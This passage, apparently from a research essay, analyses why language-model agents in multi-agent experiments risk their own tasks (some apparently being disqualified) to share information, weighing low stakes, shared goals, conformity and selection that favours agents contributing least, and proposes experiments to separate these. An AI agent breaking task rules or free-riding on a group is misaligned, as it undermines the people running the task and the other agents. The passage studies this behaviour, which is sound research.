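An agent that thinks it has already failed has a *q* near zero, so it has almost nothing to lose. This explanation fits the disqualified agents well, but not those that still expected to succeed.

Shared goals could explain more of the cases. If *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.4, the expected loss from the risk is 0.2. An agent with an α of 0.2 should accept it if the information would raise the success rates of more than 20 others by 5 percentage points each. An agent can therefore have reason to take a risk for a large group even if it cares little about each member. Okada and colleagues estimated that their agents put a weight of only 0.21 on their partner's outcome, compared with 0.34 for people, and 42% of the agents had a weight of zero or less. The information might also have helped the agent that took the risk, in which case it needn't have cared about the others at all.

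Pressure from other agents could plausibly make an agent take risks, because language models often conform to a majority. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that majorities could sway a group's decision even when its moderator initially disagreed. But an agent usually loses nothing by going along with an opinion, so this doesn't show that pressure would be enough to make it risk its own task.

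Selection can work against such risk-taking. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines a game in which groups of language models must together contribute enough to reach a target. When models competed only within one small group, selection favoured the one that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often than when the researchers picked a model at random. A developer that keeps the top-scoring agent from each team could likewise select agents that contribute too little.

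Experiments could separate the explanations by changing one term at a time. They could raise *q* by giving agents a fresh chance at their own task, set *G* to zero by making the information useless to others, and reduce *c* by letting agents refuse in private. If agents stopped taking risks only when they had something to lose, low stakes would best explain the risk-taking.
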